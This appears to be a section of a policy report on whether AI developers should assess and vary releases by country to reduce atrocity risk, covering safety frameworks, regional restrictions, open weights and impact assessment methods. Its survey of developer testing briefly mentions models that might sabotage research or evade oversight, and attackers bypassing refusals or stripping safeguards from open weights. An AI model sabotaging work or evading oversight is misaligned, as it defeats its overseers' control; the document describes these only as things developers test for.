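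Chatbots are also harder for outside groups to monitor. Human Rights Myanmar could study Facebook because the posts were public, but chatbot conversations are private. A local group would see only what people chose to publish, and often wouldn't know which system had produced it.

An AI developer can test much more before a launch than Facebook could. Facebook could not have known exactly what people in Myanmar would post, but a developer can ask its model for anti-Rohingya propaganda in Burmese before anyone in the country can use it. The posts in the Facebook study suggest what to ask for. Only about 1% called for imminent violence, although the group had left out the most dangerous posts because it reported them at once. Slurs and mockery appeared in 75%, accusations that a whole group was criminal in 61%, and invented events or quotations in 22%. A model that refuses to write calls for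 violence could therefore still fail a test based on these posts.

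## What AI developers assess before release and what they can vary by country

Asking a model for anti-Rohingya propaganda in Burmese would be a small addition to the testing that AI developers already do. But their published safety frameworks concentrate on a few abilities that could cause a catastrophe anywhere, not on what might happen in a particular country. Developers vary their releases by country, mostly for legal, commercial and security reasons. The practical half of the argument's fourth premise is that they could use the same measures to reduce the risk of atrocities.

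### What developers test

In a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 98% agreed that companies trying to build AI with human-level abilities should assess the risks before deployment (cited in Koessler and Schuett, 2023, *Risk assessment at AGI companies*).

The leading developers organise this work around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they consider a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI wrote in May 2026 to meet European and Californian rules.

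| Risk | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold, under loss of control |
| Loss of control over the model | Threshold | Threshold | Provisional threshold |
| Large-scale manipulation of people | No threshold | Provisional threshold | Recognised as a risk, but no threshold |

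OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives more detail on the company's tests for misuse. Staff use a version of the model that rarely refuses, to find out the most an attacker could get out of it. For biological weapons, they ask about five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the pathogen. If the model scores above a preset level, an internal advisory group decides whether it has crossed the threshold or needs closer study. Staff then test the safeguards by checking whether attackers can get round the model's refusals, whether monitoring would catch them in time, and whether limiting access to trusted users would be enough.

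In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards because the model had reached this level. The details of OpenAI's tests may soon change, because eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

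Developers also run alignment tests, which examine whether the model itself might deceive people or work against them. Anthropic looks for signs that a model could sabotage the company's research, for example by influencing how staff train its successors. Google DeepMind tests whether a model understands its situation well enough to evade basic oversight. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI brought in four outside organisations in November 2026 to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

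Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind mentions countries in conflict, local languages or mass violence in its framework, and none of OpenAI's thresholds concerns them. The companies may address these subjects elsewhere. Anthropic leaves risks short of a global catastrophe to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI (2025) describes a network of outside testers that includes civil society groups and covers "societal harms". Some of that work may well deal with particular countries, but outsiders can't tell how much it influences a release.

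### Capability thresholds and country assessments

Capability thresholds are based on what a model can do for any user, anywhere. A model can stay below all of them and still be dangerous in one country, because its safeguards are weak in the local language or because the interior ministry is a customer. A country assessment estimates how people there are likely to use the model and the likely consequences.

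A worldwide average can easily hide such a problem. Suppose a model refuses 80% of requests for incitement in Tigrinya and 99% in every other language, and that one test request in 1,000 is in Tigrinya. The overall refusal rate would be 98.98%, almost the same as 99%, even though requests in Tigrinya would succeed 20 times as often as the others.

Developers still have good reasons to begin with thresholds. A pathogen can spread worldwide from wherever someone makes it, so having different safeguards for Norway and Chad would achieve little. A developer can test a model's weapons capabilities in-house and compare the results with the previous model's, but it has no comparable test for what a militia will do. Ranking countries also requires political judgements about governments, including some that are customers.

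OpenAI makes the most explicit case for a short list of risks. Its Preparedness Framework sets five criteria that a risk must meet before the company tracks it closely. The table applies these criteria to a mass killing that an AI system makes more likely or more deadly.

| OpenAI's criterion | Does an AI-assisted mass killing meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plausible: AI could cause the harm by an identifiable route | Yes, through surveillance or incitement |
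| Measurable: tests can track the potential for harm | Partly. Tests can show whether a model writes incitement, but not whether anyone acts on it |
| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Often. The Early Warning Project's threshold is 1,000 deaths |
| Net new: the same people could not do it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Usually not |
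| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly remedy it | Debatable. Deaths are permanent, but there is often time to respond before most of them |

OpenAI's "net new" criterion is the biggest obstacle. The organisers of the Rwandan genocide did not need AI, and most governments that want to massacre civilians can already do it. The criterion makes sense for finding new kinds of catastrophe, but it can exclude a product that makes an old kind worse. It might still be met if AI let a small armed group afford propaganda in five languages, because it covers cost and the type of perpetrator.

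OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reached different conclusions about persuasion, the ability closest to incitement. OpenAI removed it from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, arguing that it did not fit the criteria and that many of the risks needed society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead restrict political campaigning in its terms of service and monitor use after release. Five months later, Google DeepMind added a category for "harmful manipulation". The company told Axios that it had developed new tests, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

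Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for highly manipulative models, partly because the harm would develop slowly and societies could defend themselves. That assumption is reasonable in a country with independent newspapers and courts, but it was a poor one in Myanmar in 2017, where the army itself was running the propaganda campaign and many Facebook users were new to the internet. Developers could learn how well a society can defend itself from a country assessment, but not from testing the model.

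A private contract with a security ministry could be more dangerous to a minority than a chatbot with a million users. Google DeepMind's suggestion that small, private deployments may be much less risky than large public ones therefore needs the same correction.

Google DeepMind's standard allows the release of a model that has reached a misuse threshold only if safeguards reduce the "increase in likelihood of harm" from the deployment to an acceptable level. This is already close to the idea of added risk. When a harm depends on local conditions, nobody can estimate that increase without knowing where people will use the model, so a country assessment would supplement the existing tests. Koessler and Schuett describe a standard tool that could combine the two, a risk matrix that sets the severity of a harm against the vulnerability of whatever it threatens.

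All three companies consider rivals' models when they judge how much risk their own would add, but they set different limits. Google DeepMind treats a rival's weaker safeguards as a reason to expect its own model to add little risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it promises to stay more protective than the rival and to announce the change. Anthropic requires its board and an independent trust to approve the risk report if the comparison with rivals plays a major part in the decision. A country assessment would benefit from a rule like Anthropic's.

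### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk with "a significant impact on the Union market" because of either the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under that wording, a massacre in Ethiopia would not count unless it had a significant effect inside the EU. A regulator might read the definition more broadly, but a developer that left Ethiopia out of its assessment would have a strong defence.

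European rules have still broadened the risks that developers consider. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This brings back much of what OpenAI dropped in 2025. But OpenAI has no risk tiers for manipulation, calls its approach exploratory, and says that monitoring after deployment may address the risk better than testing beforehand.

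The same document covers California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths in a single incident, a much lower threshold than the Early Warning Project's 1,000. But OpenAI's threshold applies to each incident separately, so a militia that killed 40 people in each of 30 villages would kill 1,200 without any one attack reaching 50.

The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment is closer to a country assessment, because it examines a system in the setting where people will use it. Public bodies, companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance will have to do one before they first use a high-risk system. A 2026 amendment postponed this duty until December 2027. The duty falls on the organisation using the system, not the developer, and does not cover an interior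 ministry outside the EU.

The United Nations Development Programme's *When AI governs, who guards our rights?* (2026) describes a human rights assessment of a Croatian school's plan to personalise lessons with a language model, using pupils' grades, behaviour and, for some, health records. The assessment found that six rights were at stake, including dignity and education, and that the system might implicitly label some children as less able. The school considered ways to reduce the harm, then decided not to go ahead. A test of the model's capabilities could not have led to that decision, because the problem was how the school planned to use the model. The report adds that companies usually carry out human rights assessments for a whole business or sector, and seldom for one AI tool.

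The main federal commitments in the United States are voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These steps concern how companies check themselves, and none is specific to a country. Heightened due diligence under the UN Guiding Principles is also voluntary, but it is closer to what an atrocity assessment would need.

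### What a developer can change in one country

A developer that found a serious danger in one country would have at least six options short of cancelling the release everywhere. The table shows how easily the developer could reverse each option and how people might get around it.

| Option | How easily a developer can reverse it | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the country | Within hours | A VPN (software that disguises a user's location), a foreign account, or another company's app built on the same model |
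| Leaving out a language or feature | Within days | A translation tool or a rival's product |
| Giving vetted groups access first | Easy to widen, but harder to narrow once people depend on the system | Shared or stolen accounts |
| Monitoring accounts more closely | At any time | Coded language, or requests spread over many accounts |
| Stricter safeguards during a crisis | Within hours, if engineers have prepared them | Another model, or a foreign account if the safeguards depend on location |
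| Refusing government customers | By signing a new contract | Resellers, front companies or another supplier |

Reversing a decision about a country does not undo its effects. If a developer left Chad out of a release and then changed its mind, people there would still have lost months of use. If the developer sold a system to a security ministry and then cancelled the contract, the ministry would keep any list of suspects it had already made with the system.

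**Country availability.** OpenAI and Anthropic already withhold their services from some countries, including China and Russia. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned by firms in unsupported countries such as China, citing legal, regulatory and security risks. No developer seems to have excluded a country because forecasters considered a mass killing likely there. Blocking a country keeps out ordinary users much more effectively than intelligence agencies, which can easily obtain foreign accounts.

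**Languages and features.** A developer can hold back a feature in some countries, as OpenAI did when it launched its video generator, Sora, in December 2024 without the EU or the UK and added them a few months later. Fake recordings can still arrive from abroad, so holding back a feature is most useful where the likely perpetrators are local and have few alternatives. Restricting a language is harder. A developer can block a model from replying in Amharic, but users can ask in English and translate the answer, and Amharic speakers would lose the model's help. Holding back only Amharic voice cloning until local testers have checked the safeguards would take much less away from them.

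**Staged access.** Developers often release a model to trusted testers first, and Anthropic exempts some trusted users from filters that apply to everyone else. In a high-risk country, the first users could be hospitals, newsrooms and human rights groups, who would also notice local slurs that the safeguards miss. There seems to be no public example of a developer doing this because of atrocity risk. Vetting could endanger these groups, since a government that obtained the list of approved users would learn who was documenting its abuses.

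**Account monitoring** works even when a location check has failed. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned an account, probably linked to a Chinese government body, whose user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system to track the travel of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so the user had already got round the country restriction. The case shows that monitoring can detect preparations for persecution, but not how many similar requests it misses. Monitoring software has to work in the local language, a requirement Meta failed to meet in Tigray. Closer monitoring also creates records of what activists ask, so a developer needs to decide in advance how long to keep them and how to respond if a government demands them.

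**Stricter safeguards during a crisis.** The nearest example from an AI developer is Google's announcement in March 2024 that it had begun to restrict which election questions its Gemini chatbot would answer in India before the country's general election. Google took similar steps in other countries that year. It was worried about wrong answers, but a developer could use the same method to tighten safeguards when an atrocity forecast worsens. Safeguards based on the subject of a request would often work better than those based on the user's location. If fighting broke out in Ethiopia, a developer could apply stricter checks to requests from anywhere in the world for realistic recordings of Ethiopian leaders. These checks would cover propagandists in other countries without restricting Ethiopians' questions about medicine or roads.

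**Refusing government customers** is the option that best fits the danger from surveillance, because it affects the likely perpetrator and hardly anyone else. In September 2025, for example, Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted phone calls from Palestinians on Microsoft's servers. The newspaper also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon, so one company's refusal may only change the supplier. Microsoft's refusal also came after the surveillance had begun. At Anthropic, a senior officer already reviews major contracts for consistency with the Responsible Scaling Policy, and could also review them for atrocity risk if the policy covered it.

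Developers can therefore vary a release by country, as the fourth premise requires, and can do so quickly. Excluding a whole country is the most familiar measure but probably the least suited to the danger, because it affects everyone there except the people best able to evade it. Monitoring, subject-based safeguards and refusing certain customers are more precise, but they require more staff, coverage of more languages and a willingness to offend governments. That may be why a company would prefer a list of unsupported countries.

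### Models that anyone can download

None of these options works reliably once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone can copy the files and run the model on their own computer, where the developer can't see the requests or close an account. Google DeepMind warns that releasing the weights may allow people to remove the model's safeguards. A licence can forbid incitement, but a militia is unlikely to comply. If a war starts a year later, the developer can withdraw its hosted version from the country but can't recall the copies.

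The decision to publish is therefore a decision about every country at once, including those that become dangerous later. At the average rate of 2.35 new mass killings a year, and if they begin independently of one another, the chance of at least one somewhere in the next year is:

$$1 - e^{-2.35} \approx 90\%$$

The chance that a mass killing will begin somewhere within two years is about 99%. An open-weight developer can therefore be almost certain that one will begin while people are using its model, even if no single country has more than a 10% chance. The developer can't use a forecast to decide where to withhold the model, but it can use one to choose which languages to test before publication.

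Those tests should assume that someone will try to remove the safeguards. If OpenAI intends to release a model's weights, its weapons tests include giving the model extra training, as an attacker might. A developer could likewise train a model on hate speech in Hausa or Burmese and test how persuasive its output is. If the output were persuasive, the problem would be difficult to fix. Leaving some specialised material out of the training data can make a model less useful for building weapons, but incitement mostly requires fluency, which the model also needs for its legitimate uses.

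Open models also weaken the case for withholding closed ones. The best open-weight models are now only some months behind the leading systems, so keeping a new closed model out of a country will usually only delay access to its abilities there. A six-month delay could last through a tense election but would make little difference to a conflict that lasts for years. Most people in a poor country could not run the largest open models at home because the hardware is expensive, but a government could buy it and a propagandist could rent it abroad.

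Publishing a model's weights can protect people too. A local group could adapt an open model to Tigrinya without waiting for a foreign company to support the language. During an internet shutdown, when hosted chatbots are unavailable, a smaller version running on a laptop could still translate a witness's statement or explain how to treat a wound.

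## Who bears the cost of withholding AI from high-risk countries

A developer that keeps an AI system out of a country to prevent atrocities imposes a cost on everyone there, including the people it hopes to protect. The moral half of the argument's fourth premise is that it could justify this cost to them. The case for caution is simple:

1. A mass killing is among the worst things that can happen to a country, and nobody can undo it.
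2. The likely victims have not agreed to a higher risk of one.
3. Waiting for an AI system costs people little.

A developer that accepted all three claims would stay out of a high-risk country until it had good evidence that the release was safe.

Nobody disputes that mass killing is grave and irreversible, but so is a death from an illness that a nurse with an AI system might have caught. A massacre can also destroy a community or start a war, so it deserves extra weight. Even then, only the added risk counts against the release. Suppose a release raised a 7.5% risk by a twentieth, and the killing would claim 10,000 lives:

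$$0.075 \times 0.05 \times 10{,}000 = 37.5 \text{ expected deaths}$$

To make up for those deaths, the system would have to save one life for every 2.7 million users in a country where 100 million people use it, and one for every 13,000 in a country with 500,000 users. If the added risk grew in proportion to the number of users, the required rate would be the same in both countries. But the dead would mostly belong to one targeted group, while most of the benefits would go to other people. Many people would reject that trade if the benefits were only conveniences, however many users enjoyed them. The trade is easier to defend if the system saves lives and the targeted group can use it too.

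The likely victims haven't agreed to lose access either. A developer could answer that harming people is worse than failing to help them, much as the Oversight Board told Meta to give more weight to harms its product might cause. That distinction is reasonable, but weaker when a militia does the killing and the developer supplied a general-purpose tool.

The burden of waiting depends on what the developer withholds and for how long. Most people would hardly notice if voice cloning arrived a month after an election instead of a month before. But if the developer withholds a whole system until a country leaves the high-risk list, people there could wait many years, as India shows.

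### India as a test case

India is fourth on the 2025–26 list, with a 7.5% chance of a new mass killing over two years. It is also a democracy. By November 2026, it had more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). It already had over 100 million weekly users that February, according to *印度ChatGPT周活跃用户超美国，登顶全球最大市场* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

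The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Rising Mass Atrocity Risks in India* reports that India ranked second in the 2021–22 assessment and had been in the top 15 for five years. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a rule against launching in the top 15 countries would have kept it out of India from the start. The 2025–26 assessment found no mass killing in progress there, according to *The red flags all around us*, an editorial in the Indian newspaper DT Next. That doesn't necessarily make the forecasts wrong, but the rule would have denied ChatGPT to more than a billion people for years.

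The Early Warning Project's model includes data on political institutions, so its 7.5% estimate for India already takes the country's elections into account. If a developer exempted India because it has elections, courts and a lively press, it would be counting the elections again and reducing the same risk twice. An exemption makes more sense if it is based on how much risk the AI would add. For example, Indian journalists might expose a fabricated video before it did much harm. A developer would need to check whether that is likely in India, and do the same for Indonesia and Guinea.

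India's size is a better reason to exempt it. The 1,000-death threshold is the same for a country of ten million people as for one of 1.4 billion, so the same score means much less danger to the average Indian than to the average person in a small country. But this reasoning would also exempt China, Pakistan and Nigeria.

A developer might exempt its largest markets because more people benefit there or because it earns more there, and outsiders can't easily tell which. OpenAI has a large commercial interest in India, where 凤凰网 reports that it plans offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru and is working with the Tata Group on data centres that would start at 100 megawatts. Excluding Chad and Niger would cost it almost nothing. An exemption for India could still be principled if the developer published its criteria in advance and applied them equally to countries where it earns little.

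It would be simpler to drop the rule. The Early Warning Project suggests that readers of its list ask whether high-risk countries are "receiving enough attention", so using the list as a reason to avoid those countries would be the opposite of its intended use.

### Three weeks without Fable 5

People in India have already lost access to AI models, though for a reason unrelated to atrocities. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing national security, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. India accounted for 5.8% of the use of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.ai, second only to the United States, according to The Wire's *Days After Reports of 'Allowing' India, US Govt Asks Anthropic to Suspend*.

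*Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports that within days of the shutdown, Indians were proposing a national AI fund of ₹500 billion a year (about $5 billion) and urging companies to adopt open and Chinese models. One executive quoted in Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Ban Sparks India Inc.’s Call for Sovereign AI* distinguished guardrails from "gatekeeping", meaning restricting a technology even after it has safeguards. But Outlook Business reports that Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of Tata Sons, thought India should concentrate on applications instead of building its own frontier models.

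It is less clear that users switched. In *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) reported that Chinese companies had made the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform offering many developers' models. But the order came on the Friday evening of the week his figures cover, so Chinese models must have been popular already. Governments may react more slowly and for longer. In July a Ukrainian official said his country would favour AI it could run on its own servers, because providers can restrict or switch off remote systems (Marchandon and Lo Nostro, 2026, *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says*). If excluded countries make the same choice, the developer will no longer be able to monitor misuse there.

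### Banks that left Somalia

Banks made a similar decision about Somalia. Somalis abroad sent home about $1.3 billion a year, which Oxfam put at 25–45% of the economy. They sent it through money transfer companies, which need bank accounts. In 2011, after a court convicted two women of sending money to a Somali terrorist group, a Minnesota bank announced it would close these accounts, according to MPR News' *Humanitarian groups urge banks to ease remittances to Somalia* (2013). Merchants Bank of California, which handled 60–80% of transfers from the United States to Somalia, closed the companies' accounts in February 2015.

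Somali families had the most to lose when U.S. remittance channels closed. In Garowe Online's *Somalis panic as cash flow dries up after U.S. remittance lifeline cut*, the aid group Adeso estimates that 40% of Somalis relied on remittances for daily needs. One elderly blind man's only income was $50 a month from a relative in America. Traders moving thousands of dollars were affected first. Aid agencies were also at risk because they had used transfer companies to deliver nearly $80 million in emergency cash and vouchers, according to Devex's *When financial regulations threaten a Somali lifeline*.

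There seems to be no evidence that armed groups lost money. A 2015 opinion piece in Common Dreams reported that some transfer companies had begun moving funds outside the banking system, where the authorities would find them harder to trace. Aid groups asked the banks to judge each transfer company separately and help the weaker ones meet the required standard. The Humanitarian Policy Group's *Counter-terrorism, bank de-risking and financial access in Somalia* likewise recommended managing the risk instead of trying to avoid it.

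Withholding AI would usually do less harm than cutting off remittances, because few people depend on a chatbot as a Somali family depends on money from abroad. But AI developers face incentives similar to those of the banks. A bank that kept handling remittances risked prosecution over one bad transfer, and if it stopped, almost all of the harm fell on other people.

### Software companies in Sudan and Syria

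The closest comparison is with American software companies that restricted access more than sanctions required (over-compliance). The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Sudan in 2017. Six years later, according to *Sanctions and digital rights* (2023) by the digital rights group Access Now, Sudanese people still had difficulty using Apple's and Google's app stores and could not get most paid apps. The group explains that companies' lawyers prefer to avoid any chance of a fine, particularly where the company would earn little.

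Sudanese campaigners described the effects of American sanctions in 2014. The writer Dalia Haj-Omar said that volunteers who mapped floods and other crises could not get American mapping tools, and that universities relied on pirated software, often full of malware. Mohammed Hashim Kambal, who coordinated the campaign, called on Washington "to make the sanctions smarter" rather than lift every sanction on a government that he accused of atrocities.

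Syrians could not easily download secure versions of Signal or WhatsApp because Google's app store was unavailable, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), another digital rights group. Access Now reports that the Assad government responded to the restrictions by opening its own store with copies of foreign apps, which raised fears of surveillance because the government was known for spying on its citizens.

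Access also returned slowly. On 23 May 2025 the US Treasury allowed technology companies to serve Syria. Google's Gemini became available there without a VPN more than 15 months later (Deeb, 2026, *Google Gemini now directly accessible in Syria without VPN*). That same month The Media Line found that the Microsoft Store worked for some Syrians but not others. *هل ينهي رفع التصنيف مشكلة الحجب الرقمي؟* ("Will lifting the designation end the digital blocking?"), by البيك, points out that the United States listed Syria as a state sponsor of terrorism in 1979, before the web existed. Decades later, people still cited that listing as a reason to keep Syrians off online services.

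Exceptions for deserving users are hard to arrange once a service has been cut off. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the email service Mailchimp cut off Russian users, including human rights groups that opposed the war. It later set up an appeals channel, but by June 2023 Access Now knew of only two organisations it had helped. One recovered its account, and the other could download its subscriber list.

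Access Now campaigns against broad restrictions, so it had reason to look for cases like these. It also did not measure what the sanctioned governments lost. It supports narrower measures, such as keeping surveillance equipment from Myanmar's military. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be refusing to sell to a security ministry.

### What people in high-risk countries gain from AI

The best evidence of benefits comes from places at peace. In Benin City, Nigeria, World Bank researchers tested a six-week after-school programme in which pupils used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot with a teacher's guidance. In results published in 2025, those pupils scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than others on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The other pupils had no extra lessons, so the additional teaching may explain some of the gain.

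OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health studied nearly 40,000 patient visits in Kenya in 2025. Doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without one. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better, and OpenAI had an interest in a good result.

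There is more evidence of demand for AI in India than of benefit from it. Dhruvaraj (2026) reported in *India is OpenAI’s biggest student market globally* that OpenAI is providing more than 100,000 ChatGPT licences to institutions including AIIMS New Delhi, a leading public hospital and medical school.

There seem to be no comparable trials in Sudan, Chad or Myanmar. The benefits there could be smaller, because electricity and internet connections are unreliable, or larger, because people may otherwise have no doctor or teacher. A developer that takes unmeasured harms seriously should also take these unmeasured benefits seriously.

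### Objections to the list itself

Some critics object to the list itself, even before anyone uses it to withhold AI. DT Next's editorial took the warning about India seriously but called the US Holocaust Memorial Museum "a supposedly independent organisation mandated by the US Congress". Such critics have a fair point about the project's method, which leaves out killing by foreign armies, so a country's score does not count civilians its forces kill abroad.

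*AI Governance from the South* (S. and Sanjay, 2026) summarises a discussion in New Delhi among researchers and campaigners, many from Asia, Africa and Latin America. It argues more broadly that rich countries increasingly decide how companies build and deploy AI, while communities in the Global South bear many of the consequences. It also argues that the emphasis on "AI safety" directs attention to technical and often speculative risks, and away from existing inequalities. It calls for "non-discriminatory access" to computing power, data and skilled staff. Access to an American chatbot would not meet this demand, because it is for the means to build AI. The paper also calls for firm limits on harmful AI, so it does not support releasing every system everywhere.

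The g7+, a group of about 20 conflict-affected countries, tried to replace outsiders' labels by developing a method for members to assess their own fragility. This gives them more control over how others describe them, but a government planning a massacre is unlikely to report it. Civil society groups would be a better check on an outside ranking.

A ranking can also mislead the public. Clarion India's *India Faces High Risk of Large-scale Violence, Warns US Holocaust Museum* gave the chance of a mass killing as 75%, ten times the actual estimate. If a technology company then withdrew, people might take the withdrawal as confirmation of the danger, and a minority that already felt threatened would have more reason to panic. A government could also punish local researchers for helping the company, or promote a state-run replacement, as Syria's government did.

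A developer could avoid some of these problems by keeping its ranking of dangerous countries private, as Meta does, but people can't challenge a decision that nobody has explained to them. Access Now recommends that companies tell users why they have lost access and how to appeal. A developer could do that, and publish its criteria, without publishing the ranking.

### Withholding or investing in safeguards

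The alternative to withholding is to release the system and spend more on language testing, local staff and monitoring. Nobody seems to have measured whether this reduces violence. Meta's failure in Tigray also shows that a promise to invest achieves little without a budget.

The evidence that withholding AI prevents violence is weak, and the evidence that it harms ordinary people is much stronger. In Sudan and Syria, people went without useful services for years, and there is little sign that this stopped those responsible for atrocities. A developer that stays in a country can also watch for misuse and tighten safeguards if the danger grows. Ten testers in each of the 30 highest-risk countries, at an assumed $60,000 per tester, would cost $18 million a year, which a company building data centres can afford.

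The dispute over Fable 5 ended with conditions of this kind. The US government lifted its order after about three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for its models and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The government can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic doesn't meet its commitments. The case shows that a government with serious security concerns was willing to accept conditions in place of a ban, though not that the conditions work.

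Withholding AI is easier to justify when it is narrow and short, such as delaying voice cloning in Hausa until someone has tested the safeguards. To keep the delay from becoming permanent, the developer could set an end date and require a senior manager to justify any extension publicly, even if the reason is that the company has not hired Hausa-speaking testers.

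## What an AI impact assessment for one country would require

To choose between delaying a feature and releasing it with safeguards, a developer needs an estimate of what the system would do in the country concerned. The argument's third premise is that assessors can make this estimate before release. Several organisations have published methods that cover part of the work, and a developer could combine them.

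### What existing methods offer

The most practical framework is SAFE AI, which the British government funded to help humanitarian organisations decide whether and how to use AI. *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses of AI into three tiers.

| Tier | Kind of use | Typical time to assess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal advice that staff can easily reverse | 1 to 2 days |
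| 2 | Influences decisions such as who receives aid first, with a person overseeing them | 1 to 2 weeks |
| 3 | Directly affects people's access to aid, protection or information | Varies |

A public voice assistant in a country at war would belong in Tier 3. Each stage, from the first idea to deployment, includes a "decision gate", where the organisation chooses whether to proceed, redesign, pause or stop. The team that builds the system should not be the body that approves it. McElhinney and colleagues also list six conditions under which an organisation should hold back if it can't fix the problem:

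- affected people have no way to challenge a harmful result
- nobody is clearly responsible for the system
- it reuses people's data in ways they would not expect
- it has a disproportionate effect on people who can't opt out
- it replaces essential human judgement
- the main reason for using AI is urgency, cost or a donor's expectations

The framework is for aid agencies, which usually know whom a system will serve. A public product also reaches people who want to use it for violence, so a developer has to study them as well. Independent audits, which would show whether organisations follow the framework, were still being planned in May 2026.

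*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) concentrates on testing the model itself. The researchers choose a task in which a model could harm people's rights, measure how often and how badly it goes wrong, and judge what the results mean for each right. In their trial, they used 12 versions of the instructions to ask five models for headlines for news articles about Donald Trump's false claim, in a 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets.

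Across the five models, 18.5% of the headlines failed to correct the claim. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did best, at 13.8%, and Llama 4 Maverick did worst, at 24.8%. But 72.8% of Claude's uncorrected headlines mentioned ethnicity, the highest share of any model, so about one in ten of all its headlines both left the claim uncorrected and mentioned ethnicity. Newer models have replaced all five, but the approach is still useful because a count of errors alone would not have shown who was likely to suffer from them.

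The software that sorted the headlines agreed with human readers only 79% of the time, so small differences between the models may not be real. The trial also covered only American news in English. Raman and colleagues do not measure whether anyone can remedy a harm, because that depends on the organisation using the model.

BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025) covers a wider range of harms. An assessor considers how a generative AI product could affect each internationally recognised human right. BSR warns that small harms can add up, as when an image generator repeats the same stereotype thousands of times, and that people can combine harmless-looking outputs from several tools to get round each tool's safeguards. The method is mostly qualitative and does not replace technical tests. When the guide came out, BSR and others had done many such assessments of AI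 products for companies, but nobody had published one in full, so other developers had few examples to follow.

The Council of Europe's 2024 HUDERIA method covers the harm an AI system could do to democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. Assessors analyse the context, consult affected people, assess the risks and plan how to reduce them. The method is general enough to apply to any AI system, so an assessor would have to add the questions about armed groups and ethnic violence.

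Together with atrocity forecasting, these methods suggest a procedure of nine steps:

1. Use a risk list and current warnings to select countries for study.
2. Ask local analysts to describe the conflict, using the UN Framework.
3. Link each of the system's abilities to a risk factor by a stated pathway.
4. Test the system in local languages with local experts.
5. Judge the added risk against the tools people there already have.
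6. Compare the release options.
7. Have a named person decide and record the reasons.
8. Fix triggers and responses in advance.
9. Monitor use, accept complaints and put harm right.

### Steps 1 and 2: choosing a country and describing its conflict

Suppose that in June 2026 a developer begins an assessment of a voice assistant that it plans to launch in Ethiopia on 1 October, in Amharic and Tigrinya. People could phone the assistant and ask it questions. It could also write and narrate speeches, transcribe recordings, and speak in a voice copied from a one-minute sample. The events in Ethiopia described in this example are real, but the developer, the assistant, the analysts' findings, the test results and the decisions are invented.

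Ethiopia is an obvious country to study because it ranks 13th on the Early Warning Project's 2025–26 list and is the subject of a detailed recent warning, the Alliance for Peacebuilding's *Trouble Has Horns to Hold* (2025), by Ethiopian and American experts on preventing atrocities. Ethiopia had been in the project's top ten for five years in a row when the Alliance published the warning on 12 December, but it fell just outside the top ten when the new list came out three days later. A developer that studied only the top ten would have dropped Ethiopia nine months before war returned. A safer rule would include every country that had been in the top 30 on any of the last three lists, had a mass killing in progress or was the subject of a detailed warning.

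A launch can also affect a country the developer didn't choose. Tigrinya is the most widely spoken language in Eritrea, so a Tigrinya assistant would be useful to Eritrean propagandists and officials even if the developer offered it only in Ethiopia.

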